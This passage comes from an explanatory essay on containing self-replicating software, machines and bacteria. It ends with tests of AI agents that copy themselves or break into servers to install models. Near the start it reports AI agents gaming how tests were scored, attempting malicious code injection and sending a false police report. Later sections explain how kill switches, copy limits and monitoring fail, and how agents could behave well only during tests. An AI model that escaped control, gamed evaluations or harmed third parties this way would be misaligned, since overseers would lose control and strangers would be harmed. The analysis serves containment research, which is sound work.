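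The agents seem to have been looking for information about how the test was scored, because many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. Isolating the agents from each other mattered here, as well as isolating them from the internet. METR found that the agents together reached milestones that none could have reached alone, partly because some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group. A safety test on one agent at a time would not have shown this cooperation.

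METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 full records, each extremely long. The data lacked a small part of the agents' activity, and the investigators had to leave much of the reading to other AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. The numbers are therefore approximate, but there is little doubt about the scale of the incident. METR (2026) wrote on 31 August that an initial scan of its own tests had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties.

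Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 tried and failed to get malicious code into a real software project during a July test by the UK's AI Security Institute. When Anthropic replayed the run from one point, Mythos 5 started the attack in 83 per cent of replays, while three other models did so in 0 to 13 per cent. The harm from a leaky test environment thus depends heavily on which model is inside it.

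A closed internet connection is the safer default for a test environment, because leaving it open by mistake can harm strangers, while closing it by mistake loses the developer some test results. According to ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題* (2026), Anthropic disclosed further cases on 9 October, some of them from tests that used real websites on purpose. In one, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a made-up witness statement to a police tip line about an unsolved murder. The police system classed it as spam, and it never reached the investigators. Anthropic judged the effects of these cases to be minor, but decided to cut internet access in all of its internal evaluations until it had confirmed that its safeguards and monitoring worked. Tests of web search will presumably have to wait or use a copy of the web.

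## Copy limits, expiry dates and stop signals

A sealed environment limits a replicator only while the replicator stays inside it. A designer can also build a limit into the program itself, such as a maximum number of copies, an expiry date, or a shutdown command. The limit then travels with every copy, but it works only if each copy carries it out correctly.

### The Xerox worms

Shoch and Hupp (1982), in *The "Worm" Programs*, describe self-copying programs they ran at the Xerox Palo Alto Research Center. The center had over 100 Alto computers on a network, and many were idle at night. Each worm consisted of several "segments", copies of one program running on different machines. Every segment carried the number of machines the worm should occupy, so the worm had a built-in copy limit.

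An idle Alto ran a memory test that sent back a positive reply when another machine checked whether the Alto was free. A segment that needed a new machine tried network addresses one after another until it received that reply. It then sent the idle machine a request to restart over the network and supplied a copy of itself as the program to load. Nobody could force an Alto to restart this way, so the worm could not take over a busy machine. The segments sent each other regular status reports. If one stopped reporting, the others treated it as dead and one of them looked for a replacement.

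The worms also depended on the goodwill of the people whose machines they used. Users sometimes left a disk in an idle machine, so the worms contained no code that could write to a disk. A user could take a machine back at any time by restarting it.

One night Shoch and Hupp left a small worm running, and in the morning they found dozens of crashed machines. When somebody restarted the memory test on one of them, the worm soon took over the machine and crashed it again. Shoch and Hupp suspected that the program had been corrupted while being copied between machines, so that every new copy crashed as it started. This would explain why the copy limit had no effect. The worm counted only copies that sent reports, and a copy that crashed at once would never send one, so the worm would stay below its target and keep starting copies on more machines.

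The researchers could not tell which machines still held working segments, and some machines were in locked rooms. But they had included an emergency stop, and a separate control program sent out a packet instructing every segment to stop, whatever else it was doing. All worm activity ended, leaving about 100 crashed machines around the building. The corruption presumably had not affected the code that responded to the packet.

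Faults in the network could also defeat the copy limit. If somebody disconnected a cable between the two segments of a two-machine worm, each segment would treat the other as lost and start a replacement on another machine. Once the cable was back, the worm would occupy four machines. In later versions, the segments exchanged more information, and a segment that kept missing reports shut down on the assumption that it was itself at fault. The researchers also wrote a "worm watcher", a separate program that monitored the network and could shrink or stop any worm that grew beyond set limits. After these changes the worms ran without trouble, one of them for over a month.

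One worm had a timer that made each segment quit after a random interval, to test how well the worm replaced lost segments. The worm did replace them, so an expiry time on each copy does not end a population if copies reproduce before they expire. To guarantee that a lineage dies out, the expiry time must be short enough to keep R, the average number of new copies each copy makes, below 1. For Code Red, that would have meant less than about 33 minutes.

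Stopping many copies at once can overload a server. Some of the Xerox tests used as many as 120 machines, which all had to reload the memory test from a server when they finished. The server could not handle that many requests at once, so each machine waited a random time before reloading.

### The Morris worm

Robert Tappan Morris, a Cornell graduate student, built a check for existing copies into the Internet Worm he released in 1988. When a copy started on a machine, it tried to contact another copy there. If it found one, the two exchanged random numbers, and whether the sum was odd or even determined which one would quit.

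Working from three reconstructions of the worm's code, Spafford (1988) found in *The Internet Worm Program* that one copy in seven, chosen at random, skipped the check for an existing copy. He called these copies "immortal" because they also took no part in later checks. According to court documents cited in eWeek's *Who Let The Worms Out?*, Morris feared that administrators would block the worm by making their machines falsely report that they already had a copy.

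Suppose 70 copies arrive one after another at a machine that already has one. About 60 of them perform the check, and each time one of the two copies quits, so the total does not change. The other ten or so skip the check and stay. The machine now runs about 11 copies and gains another with every seven arrivals.

These extra copies can then make more. If every machine on a network already has a copy and the check always works, new arrivals add no copies and R is zero. With the one-in-seven rule, a copy that reaches 49 other infected machines adds about seven copies. Each new copy keeps its own list of machines it has infected, so it can try the same 49 again.

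The estimate of ten extra copies per 70 arrivals is probably too low, because the check had other faults. *With Microscope and Tweezers* (Eichin and Rochlis, 1989) explains that if several copies arrived within 5 to 20 seconds of each other, none found an existing copy, and all tried to become the one that listened for newcomers. Only one could succeed, and the rest got an error that exempted them from later checks. Heavily loaded machines could also respond too slowly for the check to finish, so it failed more often as copies accumulated. Even a copy that was due to quit collected lists of machines and users and tried a batch of passwords before it did so.

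Morris could have made copies quit whenever the check failed. That would have kept their numbers down but also made the worm easier to stop. A limit that outsiders can trigger helps containment, but someone who writes a worm to enter machines without permission has a reason to weaken it.

Some machines became so overloaded that they stopped working. The overload also drew attention to the worm, and a group at Berkeley worked out interim measures within 12 hours of its discovery. However, many sites had shut down their mail or disconnected from the network. Early on the first morning, a programmer at Harvard posted instructions for stopping the worm, but they took more than a day to reach part of MIT. A stop signal sent over a network can be delayed in the same way during an outbreak.

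Nobody knows how many machines the worm infected. The usual figure is 6,000, a tenth of the roughly 60,000 computers then on the Internet. Paul Graham, who was at Harvard at the time, recalled that somebody had guessed both the total and the percentage. Clifford Stoll, who surveyed the network, put the number at about 2,000 within 15 hours. Estimates of the cost are even less certain. The US General Accounting Office gave a range of $100,000 to $10 million, or between $17 and about $1,700 per machine if 6,000 were infected. Dibbell (1995) writes in *Viruses Are Good for You* that John McAfee, a pioneer of the antivirus industry, overestimated the damage tenfold, but the range is so wide that the correct figure is hard to determine.

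### Welchia's expiry date

People have also written replicators to remove other replicators. In the early 1970s a program called Reaper moved through the Arpanet, a forerunner of the Internet, finding and shutting down copies of a program called Creeper. The Welchia worm appeared in August 2003, a week after the Blaster worm. It entered Windows computers through the same flaw, removed Blaster and installed Microsoft's patch. Seltzer (2008), in *Good Worms Are a Bad Idea*, calls Welchia the most famous attempt at a worm that improves security.

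Welchia checked the computer's clock and deleted itself if the year was 2004. It therefore had about four and a half months to spread, while Code Red had needed less than a day. An expiry date limits how long an outbreak lasts, but it limits the number of copies only if it comes within a few doublings. A repair worm that starts from one copy and doubles every hour would have to expire after ten hours to stay near a thousand copies, and by then it would have repaired very few machines. Expiry also depends on the host's clock, and machines with inaccurate clocks kept Code Red going past its stopping date.

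Most of the disruption came from Welchia's search for hosts. Each copy sent messages to large numbers of addresses to see which ones answered, and the traffic clogged networks. It disrupted check-in at Air Canada and slowed the internal network of the US Navy and Marine Corps. The traffic also burdened the owners of networks that had no Blaster infections and did not need the repairs.

Schneier (2008), in *Benevolent Worms*, objects to all use of worms for patching because they patch other people's machines without their consent. He grants that patching was in a terrible state and required a great deal of pleading with users, but a worm avoids the pleading by taking the decision away from them. An expiry date does not answer this objection, because the owner has no say in the date either.

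### Could a self-copying program be beneficial?

Vesselin Bontchev, a researcher at the University of Hamburg, asked members of an online forum why they disliked the idea of a beneficial virus. His paper *Are "Good" Computer Viruses Still a Bad Idea?* sorts their answers into twelve objections and proposes a network that would address most of them.

In his proposal, a machine's owner requests the program, which does not look for hosts itself. The program and the owner's machine then check each other's digital signatures, which are codes that show who sent something and whether anyone has altered it. A single copy runs on each machine and leaves other software alone. Signed messages can update or stop every copy, and each owner can also stop the copy on their own machine. The signatures matter because an attacker who could forge a stop message could shut down a program that other people rely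 on.

| Objection | Does the consenting network answer it? |
|---|---|
| The author cannot control where it spreads | Yes, it goes only where an owner has invited it |
| Antivirus software cannot tell it from harmful viruses | Mostly, through signatures |
| It wastes resources | Partly, with one copy per machine |
| Nobody can recall a faulty version | Yes, if stop and update messages reach every copy |
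| It breaks other programs | Mostly, since it does not modify them |
| An ordinary program could do the same job | No |
| It changes data without permission | Yes |
| It may void copyright or support agreements | Yes, since it leaves other software alone |
| Attackers can adapt it | Mostly, since signatures reveal altered copies |
| It gives virus writers an excuse | No |
| Owners lose trust in their machines | Partly, since they can inspect and remove it |
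| The word "virus" puts people off | No, so he recommends another name |

Requiring an invitation in advance works better than having the program prompt the user for permission when it arrives, as Thimbleby's liveware did. Bontchev gives the example of a virus, intended to be beneficial, whose prompt interrupts a hospital computer during an urgent task for a patient. If no one is there to answer, the delay could kill the patient.

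The hardest objection to answer about self-replicating programs on a consenting network is that an ordinary program could do the same job. Bontchev's most successful example is an antivirus package on a company network, which checks each computer that logs in and offers to install the latest version of itself. Users who refuse cannot use the network. This is a good system, but most people would call it a software update, and it hardly needs self-replication because a central server could send out every copy. Bontchev admits that self-copying programs work better for only a few tasks.

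Dibbell makes a more ambitious case for them. He argues that the world's computers form one enormous parallel machine whose spare capacity goes to waste, and that programs that move and copy themselves could use it. His main examples are Ray's plan for a network-wide Tierra and General Magic's Telescript, a language for software agents that would travel between computers to buy, sell and trade information for their users. Telescript agents could run only in an interpreter and had strict limits on copying themselves. Dibbell also argues that people will keep releasing viruses anyway, so researchers should cultivate manageable ones and perhaps learn how to counter the rest.

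The computer designer Danny Hillis doubted that owners would agree. He told Dibbell that people were reluctant to give up control of even unused processor time to a program that served its own ends. The SETI@home project suggests he was only partly right. From 1999, millions of people let it use their idle computers to search radio signals for signs of alien civilisations. They were willing to donate processor time for a purpose they understood, but the software they installed did not copy itself. The project's success weakens the argument that replicators are needed to use spare capacity.

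Dibbell also interviewed a former virus writer known as Hellraiser, who had first stopped writing destructive viruses, then decided that it was wrong to put even harmless ones on other people's machines. An invitation from the machine's owner would remove that objection. A paper from the security company ESET proposes applying the same list of objections to code that governments and police plant on a target's computer. Hellraiser's objection would still hold there, because the target would never invite such code.

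### Limits in programs that evolve

Copies of the Morris worm did not inherit the exemption from the check. Each had a one-in-seven chance of skipping it, even if the copy that made it was exempt. If copies had inherited the exemption, all 49 arrivals from an exempt copy would have stayed, instead of seven. An evolving replicator can pass on such a change, which makes limits built into it much weaker.

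Suppose a program doubles in number each round and carries a counter that stops all copying after 20 rounds. This takes about 1.05 million acts of copying. If one in a million produces a mutant whose counter no longer works, there is about a 65 per cent chance that at least one such mutant appears. The ordinary programs then stop, but the mutant's descendants inherit the broken counter and continue to multiply. With a limit of ten rounds, the chance is about 0.1 per cent, because there are only 1,023 acts of copying. A second counter would reduce the chance for 20 rounds to less than one in 9,000, provided that the counters fail independently and no single mutation can disable both.

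A stop signal has a similar weakness. If one program in a million does not respond to it, that program can restore the population in about 20 doublings. Nearly all the new programs will ignore the signal too, so sending it again would have almost no effect.

Mutation can also delete the code that responds to the signal before anyone sends the signal. Suppose this code is eight of a program's 80 instructions, and copying time depends on length, as it often did in Tierra. A mutant without those eight instructions would copy itself about 11 per cent faster, and the ratio of such mutants to ordinary programs would grow a thousandfold in about 66 rounds. An operator who wanted to rely on the signal would have to test it regularly and remove every program that failed to respond, since any that remained would multiply.

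Limits imposed from outside avoid this problem because a mutation in the replicator does not alter them. Tierra's reaper deleted programs whether or not they contained any code for dying, and a worm watcher could count segments without relying on their own counters. A variant may still escape an outside limit if the measurement misses it, as happened in Ofria's tests, but evading the measurement may require a more specific change than breaking a counter.

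### Switching off a factory

NASA's 1980 summer study, *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, considered the same problem for machines. It proposed sending a "seed" of about 100 tonnes of equipment to the Moon to build a factory from lunar material. The factory could then produce another seed in about a year.

The study discussed whether people could always "unplug" such a system. A machine that can survive and reproduce in unpredictable surroundings probably needs some ability to reprogram itself, and the study recognised that it might therefore get around its designers' restraints. This assumes more than random mutation, because the machine would have to change its own behaviour in a useful way.

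People would have plenty of time to notice a problem with a factory that takes a year to reproduce. But if one factory became two and the number kept doubling every year, there would be 1,024 after ten years, and other factories would have built all but the first. Those factories would also have built the off switches, so people could rely on the switches only if somebody had inspected them or controlled their parts.

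## Control over reproduction: central production, withheld ingredients and blocked mutation

Mutation can disable a counter or shutdown routine inside a replicator, but not a factory that somebody else runs. People can therefore keep control of a step in the replicator's reproduction, either by building each copy themselves or by supplying an ingredient that it can neither find nor make. They can also let it copy itself but stop altered copies from working, so that it cannot evolve a way around the other controls.

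### A reproduction centre for robots

*Robot Evolution* proposes that evolving robots should reproduce only in a central facility. Software first mixes or mutates the parents' specifications, and machines then build a robot from the new specification. The software step can happen on any computer and does no harm by itself, so people only need to control construction. A centre that builds every robot can count them, limit how many it makes in a day, and test each one before letting it out. It can also check each specification before construction and destroy any that fail. If something goes wrong, the operators can end all reproduction by shutting the centre.

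A daily production limit caps the population. If a centre builds ten robots a day and each lasts 200 days, the population levels off at 2,000. Without the limit, a population that started with one robot and doubled every month would reach that size in 11 months and keep growing. Closing the centre takes effect gradually, because the existing robots keep working. In this example, the last would wear out 200 days later, unless somebody collected them first.

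Testing robots for safety is harder to get right than counting them. Ofria's programs in Avida passed their test by reproducing slowly during it. A robot could likewise pass by behaving well in the centre, then behave badly elsewhere, and its offspring could inherit this pattern. Checking the robot's specification avoids this problem only if someone can predict from it how the finished robot will behave, which is difficult when nobody designed the body or the control system.

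*Robot Evolution* also suggests using simulations to predict where evolution is heading, so that people can intervene early. The paper concedes that nobody can do this yet for real robots and that there may be fundamental limits to it, but notes that weather and epidemic models are useful without being right in every detail. That comparison seems reasonable for predicting how many robots there will be next month, but it is less reassuring for new kinds of behaviour, such as that of Layzell's accidental radios.

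The paper also considers value loading, an idea from the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which designers build suitable goals into a machine. For example, they might give robots no inclination to reproduce outside the centre. Mutation can change this, as it can any inherited feature, so the centre would have to check that each new robot still had no such inclination.

Even with all these measures, the paper says control could fail in three ways. Robots might get around the technical safeguards, their built-in goals might change, or people might become too fond of them to enforce the rules. The paper describes reproduction outside the centre as very unlikely, and suggests preventing it by controlling the supply of a necessary ingredient. It says robots are more likely to evade monitoring by no longer sharing data about their operation, so it recommends a compulsory recorder like those in aircraft.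 Screening new robots would catch changed goals. The paper offers no specific remedy for fondness, which might lead people to give a robot with big eyes or appealing sounds extra energy, let it reproduce, or refuse to switch it off.

Central production may make this fondness matter more. When robots can reproduce only through the centre, a feature can spread if it appeals to whoever decides which offspring to build. If operators chose appealing robots ten per cent more often than plain ones, the ratio of appealing to plain robots would triple in about 12 generations. This could happen without anyone intending it or any robot understanding it. Operators could choose parents by a fixed rule instead, though the robots may evolve to exploit loopholes in it. Some people may also come to see the robots as a form of life and object to closing the centre for that reason.

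### What robots still need from the storeroom

For now, robots depend on a central production facility to reproduce, whether or not anyone imposes it as a safeguard. The most advanced attempt to build such a facility was the Autonomous Robot Evolution project, which four universities ran from August 2018 to December 2022. In Digital Trends' *Evolving, self-replicating robots are here* (2021), Alan Winfield, one of the project's researchers, compared its aim to the way farmers breed animals.

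The project's fabricator, introduced in *The ARE Robot Fabricator* (2019), builds robots automatically. In a system of this kind, 3D printers make the body parts. Robot arms collect them, add ready-made processors, batteries, sensors and motors from a store, and assemble the robot, which then receives its software. The store is necessary because printers cannot make high-quality motors or logic boards (Eiben, *Real-World Robot Evolution*, 2021). The fabricator was still a large advance on an earlier project with swimming robots, in which people took days to weeks to build each generation by hand. But as of 2021, nobody had built a complete system in which robots reproduced and evolved in the real world.

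Eiben also wants each new robot to go through an "infancy", in which it learns to control its body and then takes a test. Robots that fail are removed from the system, and only those that pass can reproduce. He proposes this because a randomly varied body and control system may not work together, but it would also give people time to stop a bad design before it had offspring.

The store itself limits reproduction. If each robot needs one processor, 500 processors are enough for at most 500 robots, even if the operators ignore every rule. Better printers could remove this limit. Eiben imagines a facility on another planet that would work without human help, turning local soil and gases into raw material for its printers. Robots there would still reproduce only at the facility, but its own software would have to enforce any daily limit.

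### Ingredients that only people can supply

In February 1999 the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, co-sponsored a workshop on machines that would build products with molecular precision. Such machines were hypothetical, but some designs would have copied themselves. The institute's resulting guidelines state that artificial replicators must not be able to replicate in a natural, uncontrolled environment. They recommend that devices depend on a single artificial fuel or on artificial "vitamins", substances that do not occur in nature. If a machine escaped with enough of its vitamin for five copies, it and its descendants could make only five copies in total.

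The guidelines also suggest making replication depend on broadcast instructions. Von Neumann's machine carries a complete description of itself and gives a copy to its offspring. In a broadcast architecture, the machine stores no instructions but receives them from a transmitter elsewhere as it works, so it stops building if the transmitter stops. This also makes evolution harder, because a badly built machine has no faulty description to pass on. Jacobstein (2006), in *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*, describes encrypted broadcasts, which would make it harder for anyone else to take control of the machines. The scheme would still fail if a machine could record the instructions and play them back.

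*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, by Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, claims that broadcasts and vitamins together make replication almost impossible outside a highly artificial setting. That is plausible if designers include both. But Jacobstein concedes that a determined and sophisticated group could, with considerable difficulty, build replicators without them. Governments can partly control nuclear weapons by restricting fissile material, whereas these machines could use carbon, which is available everywhere.

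Chris Phoenix and Eric Drexler argued in 2004 that molecular manufacturing does not need free-living replicators, because systems that do not replicate themselves can do it more simply and efficiently (summarised in Drexler 2004, *You have been 'grey gooed'*). Such a system would resemble an ordinary factory, where specialised machines make small parts and others join them into larger ones. A machine taken out of the factory could do nothing on its own. The Foresight Institute adopted this position in the fourth version of its guidelines, a set of scorecards on which developers rate their own compliance. Developers get full marks only if their manufacturing systems contain no self-replicating machines.

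This argument removes a motive for building replicators but would not stop someone who wanted one as a weapon. It is also weaker where delivering a factory would be very expensive. In *To Evolve or Not to Evolve?*, Ellery and Eiben discuss a machine that would copy itself on the Moon from local material. If each machine built two more in every generation, one machine would become about 1.6 million in 13 generations. They reject central production on the Moon as impractical because it would give up most of this advantage. Two years later, *Robot Evolution*, which Eiben co-wrote, recommended central production. The two positions may be compatible, since a breeding programme can manage with a few robots at a time while a lunar construction project needs rapid growth.

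Ellery and Eiben would instead limit reproduction by controlling two supplies of ingredients. The Moon has very little sodium or chlorine, so the machines would need salt from Earth to make clear glass, silicone and the magnets for their motors. They would also need tungsten, nickel, cobalt and selenium from asteroid material, which people would control at a central supply near the lunar south pole. Stopping either supply would stop reproduction. However, withholding salt would not work on Mars, and any central supply would become a bottleneck as the number of machines grew.

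### Measured escape rates in biology

Genetic engineers have withheld ingredients from bacteria since the early days of cloning. *Recent advances in synthetic biosafety* describes an early strain of *E. coli* that lacked the genes to make two substances it needed, so researchers had to supply those substances. But according to *Multilayered genetic safeguards limit growth of microorganisms to defined environments*, bacteria can sometimes find such nutrients in their surroundings or get them from other microbes. Later researchers therefore made bacteria depend on amino acids that do not occur in nature. *Synthetic biology approaches to biological containment* describes a strain in which six essential genes work only with one such amino acid.

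In the 2002 edition of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) guidelines, *Appendix I. Biological Containment* requires an escape rate below one in 100 million for the higher of two containment levels, tested under laboratory conditions that represent the natural environment. Escape includes the transfer of engineered DNA to another organism as well as the survival of the original one. NIH certifies each system, and anyone who modifies a certified system must submit new data. *A robust yeast biocontainment system with two-layered regulation switch* treats the figure as the maximum for intrinsic containment in general, which is broader than the appendix's wording. According to NIH's *Research Involving Recombinant or Synthetic Nucleic Acid Molecules*, the guidelines apply to all research with these molecules at organisations that receive NIH support for such research, including projects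 with other funding.

Researchers typically measure escape by putting a known number of cells on a medium without the ingredient and counting the colonies that grow. The best-known results date from 2015. *Auxotrophy to Xeno-DNA* reports that an *E. coli* strain that needed a synthetic amino acid at three places in its essential genes showed no detectable escape after a week on solid medium or 20 days in liquid.

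Other designs have done worse. *An engineered bacterium auxotrophic for an unnatural amino acid* describes bacteria that produce a poison and need a synthetic amino acid to make the antidote. *A modular toolkit for theophylline-dependent synthetic auxotrophs via riboswitch-gated essential genes* reports tests of 18 strains that depend on theophylline, an asthma drug. The *Bacillus subtilis* result below comes from *Titrating bacterial growth and chemical biosynthesis*. The last column shows each rate applied to a trillion cells, about the number in a litre of dense culture.

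| Organism or standard | Escape rate | Escapees among a trillion cells |
|---|---|---|
| Bacteria with a poison and an antidote | 1 in 71,000 cell divisions | About 14 million |
| Theophylline-dependent strains | 1 in 34,000 to 1 in 560,000, mostly upper limits | Up to 1.8 to 29 million |
| NIH limit | 1 in 100 million | 10,000 |
| *B. subtilis* needing a synthetic amino acid | Below 1 in 2.7 billion | Fewer than 370 |

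A laboratory that met the NIH limit could therefore still have thousands of escapees in one large flask, and would need physical barriers too. The strength of a "none detected" result also depends on how many cells were tested. If none of *N* cells escapes, the true rate is below about 3/*N* with 95 per cent confidence. To show that a strain meets the NIH limit, researchers would need to test at least 300 million cells and find no escapees.

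Digital containment has no comparable accepted measure. A useful one would specify what counts as an escape, the number of copies or runs, the test conditions and how long the test lasts. The rate of incidents Anthropic found in its own tests reflected how often staff had left a connection open, so nobody could apply it to another company's tests. A more basic difficulty is that an AI agent's past escape rate may not predict its future one. Bacteria escape through random mutations, so the rate in one flask is a fair guide to the next flask under the same conditions, but an AI agent that looks for a way out may fail every test until it finds one flaw, and then succeed every time.

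### Should replicators be able to evolve?

Ellery and Eiben would, for now, prevent self-replicating machines from evolving. They doubt that people could fully control evolution, and they argue that partial control is more dangerous than none because it creates an illusion of safety. Their argument goes too far as a general rule, since a daily quota on new robots limits their numbers even if their behaviour is unpredictable. It is more convincing for evolution, because a filter that removes most harmful variants leaves the harmful ones that can pass it.

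Not everything that copies itself can evolve. *Does self-replication imply evolvability?* (2015) mentions computer viruses as an example of replicators that can't. Ellery and Eiben consider designing machines so that any mutation would stop them reproducing, but they mainly rely on error correction. One simple method is to store several copies of each instruction and use the majority version. If each of five copies of a bit has an independent one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, the chance that the majority is wrong is about one in 10¹⁷. They also suggest more efficient codes, which add a few calculated bits to a message so that the receiver can find and repair errors.

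Ellery and Eiben aim for error correction that leaves about one wrong bit in 10¹⁵. If a machine's blueprint had a billion bits, one copy in a million would then contain an error, and a population of 1.6 million would be likely to include one or two faulty copies. They accept that error correction may slow evolution without ending it, so they would also limit the number of generations, fix the control circuits so that the machines cannot learn, and let the machines receive messages but not send any.

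A system that can discard bad copies only has to detect errors, which is easier than correcting them. It can do this with a checksum, a number calculated from a file that usually changes if the file does. If a population makes 10¹² copies and one in 1,000 is corrupted, there will be a billion corrupted copies. A 32-bit checksum has about 4.3 billion possible values. If the corrupted copies' checksums are random, 0.23 of these copies will pass on average, and there is about a 21 per cent chance that at least one will. A 256-bit checksum lowers the average to about 10⁻⁶⁸ and adds 32 bytes to each copy.

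A parent that checks each copy before starting it will reject even a copy whose checking code is damaged. But an error in the running parent's memory can disable its check, and it will then start every corrupted copy it makes. Having the host do the check avoids this. The Foresight guidelines suggest encrypting the blueprint so that any copying error turns it into nonsense. With some ciphers, however, one wrong bit in the encrypted file produces only one wrong bit in the decoded version, and the mutation survives.

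Checksums and encryption don't stop deliberate rewriting. A program that writes a new version of itself can calculate a correct checksum for it, and can encrypt it again if it has the key. A digital signature is harder to replace because creating one requires the developer's secret key, though anyone can check it with the matching public key. If hosts run only programs signed with that secret key, a rewritten version will not start until someone who has the key signs it.

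Signing controls changes to the code but doesn't limit the number of copies, since an exact copy carries the same valid signature. To limit the number, the developer would have to sign a separate licence for each machine. Signatures also fail if an attacker can get bad code signed, as happened with ChainDrop. A signature covers only the files it was calculated from. The Darwin Gödel Machine changed its behaviour by rewriting the code around a fixed language model, so a signature on the model alone would have remained valid.

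### What carries over to software

To reproduce, a robot needs parts such as motors, but a program needs only a computer that will run it. Billions of people already own computers, which copy files as an ordinary function. A developer can still leave self-copying out of a program and distribute every copy from a central server, as most software companies do. This works like a reproduction centre as long as the program cannot use the host computer's own commands to copy itself. An AI agent that can run commands may be able to copy itself even if nobody wrote a copying routine for it.

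The nearest equivalent to a broadcast architecture is an agent whose AI model stays on the developer's servers. The host holds only a short program that sends the model a request whenever the agent needs to decide something. The developer can count, limit or block these requests, and blocking them would disable copies on a thousand hosts at once. But this dependence can fail, like a bacterium's dependence on a natural nutrient, because the surroundings may contain a substitute. Anyone can download the trained parameters, or weights, of an open-weight model, and switching an agent to such a model may take only a small change to its settings. A copy with somebody else's login could also keep using the original service until the owner or the developer noticed.

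An agent that carries its own model still needs enough memory and processing power to run it, so the owners of suitable machines can limit where it spreads. A developer can withhold the model's weights only until the first copy gets out, because one downloaded set can supply any number of copies. Withholding salt from a factory on the Moon, by contrast, would work even after the factory had started to multiply, because each new machine would need more salt.

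## What tests of self-copying AI models have shown

An AI agent consists of a model, whose weights fill a very large file, and a much smaller program called a harness. The harness gives the model instructions, runs the model's commands and stores its notes. An agent can copy itself with or without the weights, which largely determines what the copy needs from its host computer.

| What spreads | What the host must supply | What it still depends on |
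|---|---|---|
| The model's weights and harness | Enough memory, disk space and processing power to run the model | Nothing outside the host |
| The agent's instructions and memory | Almost any computer with an internet connection | An account with a company that runs the model |
| A self-repeating prompt | An AI application that reads the text and passes it on | The model behind that application |
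| A different model, which the first one installs | Enough memory and processing power for the installed model | The first model, if the installed one cannot continue alone |

A self-repeating prompt is text that leads an AI system to repeat it in its output. Most of the tests concern the first and last rows of the table.

### Copying onto a machine the researchers provided

In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) tested 32 systems at Fudan University in Shanghai, each combining a different open-weight model with the same harness. The researchers gave each system the credentials for a second container, a closed-off area of the same server that behaves like a separate computer, and told it to replicate itself there. They didn't tell it how, and they deliberately left some necessary software off the installation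 list. A trial succeeded if a new model and harness were running in the second container and answered a greeting.

Eleven systems succeeded at least once in ten trials. Two of them succeeded seven times. Another succeeded three times using a model with only about 14 billion parameters, small enough to run on a personal computer. An earlier paper from the group, *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024), had tested only two models.

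Ten trials per system give only a rough estimate of its success rate. A system that succeeded seven times could have a true rate anywhere from 35 to 93 per cent. A system with a true rate of 10 per cent would fail all ten trials about a third of the time, so some of the other 21 systems may also have been able to copy themselves.

The task was also fairly easy, because each system had permission to use the second container and its own files included scripts for starting the model. The experiment therefore tested whether an AI system can install its own software on a computer it is allowed to use. The UK's AI Security Institute tested seven leading models on separate parts of self-copying. The models did well at obtaining computing power but struggled to install copies of themselves and keep access to the machines. The institute cautioned that a model might pass every partial test and still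 fail the whole sequence.

### Breaking in first

In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) at Palisade Research also required the agent to break into the target. They told each agent to enter a particular web server, find a login, and install a working model and harness there. They had planted one easy flaw in each server and added no defences.

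| Model | Successes, leaving out refusals | Successes as a share of all runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 of 36 (6%) | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6 of 37 (16%) | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 29 of 36 (81%) | 73% |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 47 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0 of 85 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12 of 36 (33%) | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 9 of 47 (19%) | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 16 of 48 (33%) | 27% |

The best success rate rose from 6 per cent for Opus 4, released in May 2025, to 81 per cent for Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The improvement came in installing and starting a model, which the AI Security Institute had found difficult for earlier models, rather than in hacking. Opus 4 gained full control of the server in all 36 runs, but it transferred the model's weights in only eight and got the copy working in two. Opus 4.6 gained control in 35 runs and got the copy working in 29.

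Claude and GPT could not copy themselves in this experiment because their weights stay on their developers' servers, so they installed Qwen3.5-122B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, instead. The 81 per cent figure therefore applies only to the first copy. Qwen has to make any later copies itself, and it succeeded in 19 per cent of its own runs.

Michael Bailey doubts that these results are new and that "self-replicating" is the right word for them. His objection to the word is reasonable where Claude installs Qwen, a different model, but the Qwen models did copy their own weights. The results do have precedents. Worms have broken into computers and copied themselves since the 1980s, and Pan and colleagues had already shown AI models copying themselves. Air and colleagues combined the two by having one AI agent break into computers and copy itself.

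The researchers also tested whether the copies could make more copies. They started Qwen3.6-27B on a rented machine in Canada with a single prompt, and it spread in turn to machines in the United States, Finland and India. The three steps took 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help. This was a single demonstration. In repeated tests with Qwen3.5-122B, the success rate was 9 per cent at the second step and 6 per cent at the third. The targets had different flaws, so the lower rates do not show that copies get worse with each generation. But at 6 per cent, a copy would need about 16 attempts on suitable machines to leave an average of one successor, which is when R reaches 1.

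Palisade has also simulated an outbreak that reached 13,000 copies in twelve hours. Starting from one copy, the population would have to double about every 53 minutes, close to the average of 54 minutes per step in the four-machine chain. The simulated figure is an upper limit, because a real outbreak could keep that pace only if every attempt succeeded, every copy found another suitable machine at once, and nobody removed any copies. If only one attempt in three succeeded, as with Qwen3.6-27B, the population would grow by a third every 53 minutes and reach about 50 copies in twelve hours.

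The researchers gave the agent the server's address, so it did not have to search for targets. Every target also had the graphics processors (GPUs) needed to run the model. Few servers on the internet have them, and Air and colleagues think the main obstacle would probably be finding GPU servers that an agent could break into. They also acknowledge that real web applications rarely store logins where the agents found them.

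Experts interviewed for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* objected that copying a large model would produce a lot of suspicious network traffic. Qwen3.5-122B is about 119 gigabytes, nearly 300 million times the size of the Slammer worm. Air and colleagues reply that large transfers are routine where people work with AI models. That is reasonable for the machines most at risk, since many computers that can run these models are in such places. But on an ordinary office network, the transfer should be easy to spot.

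### A worm on 33 machines

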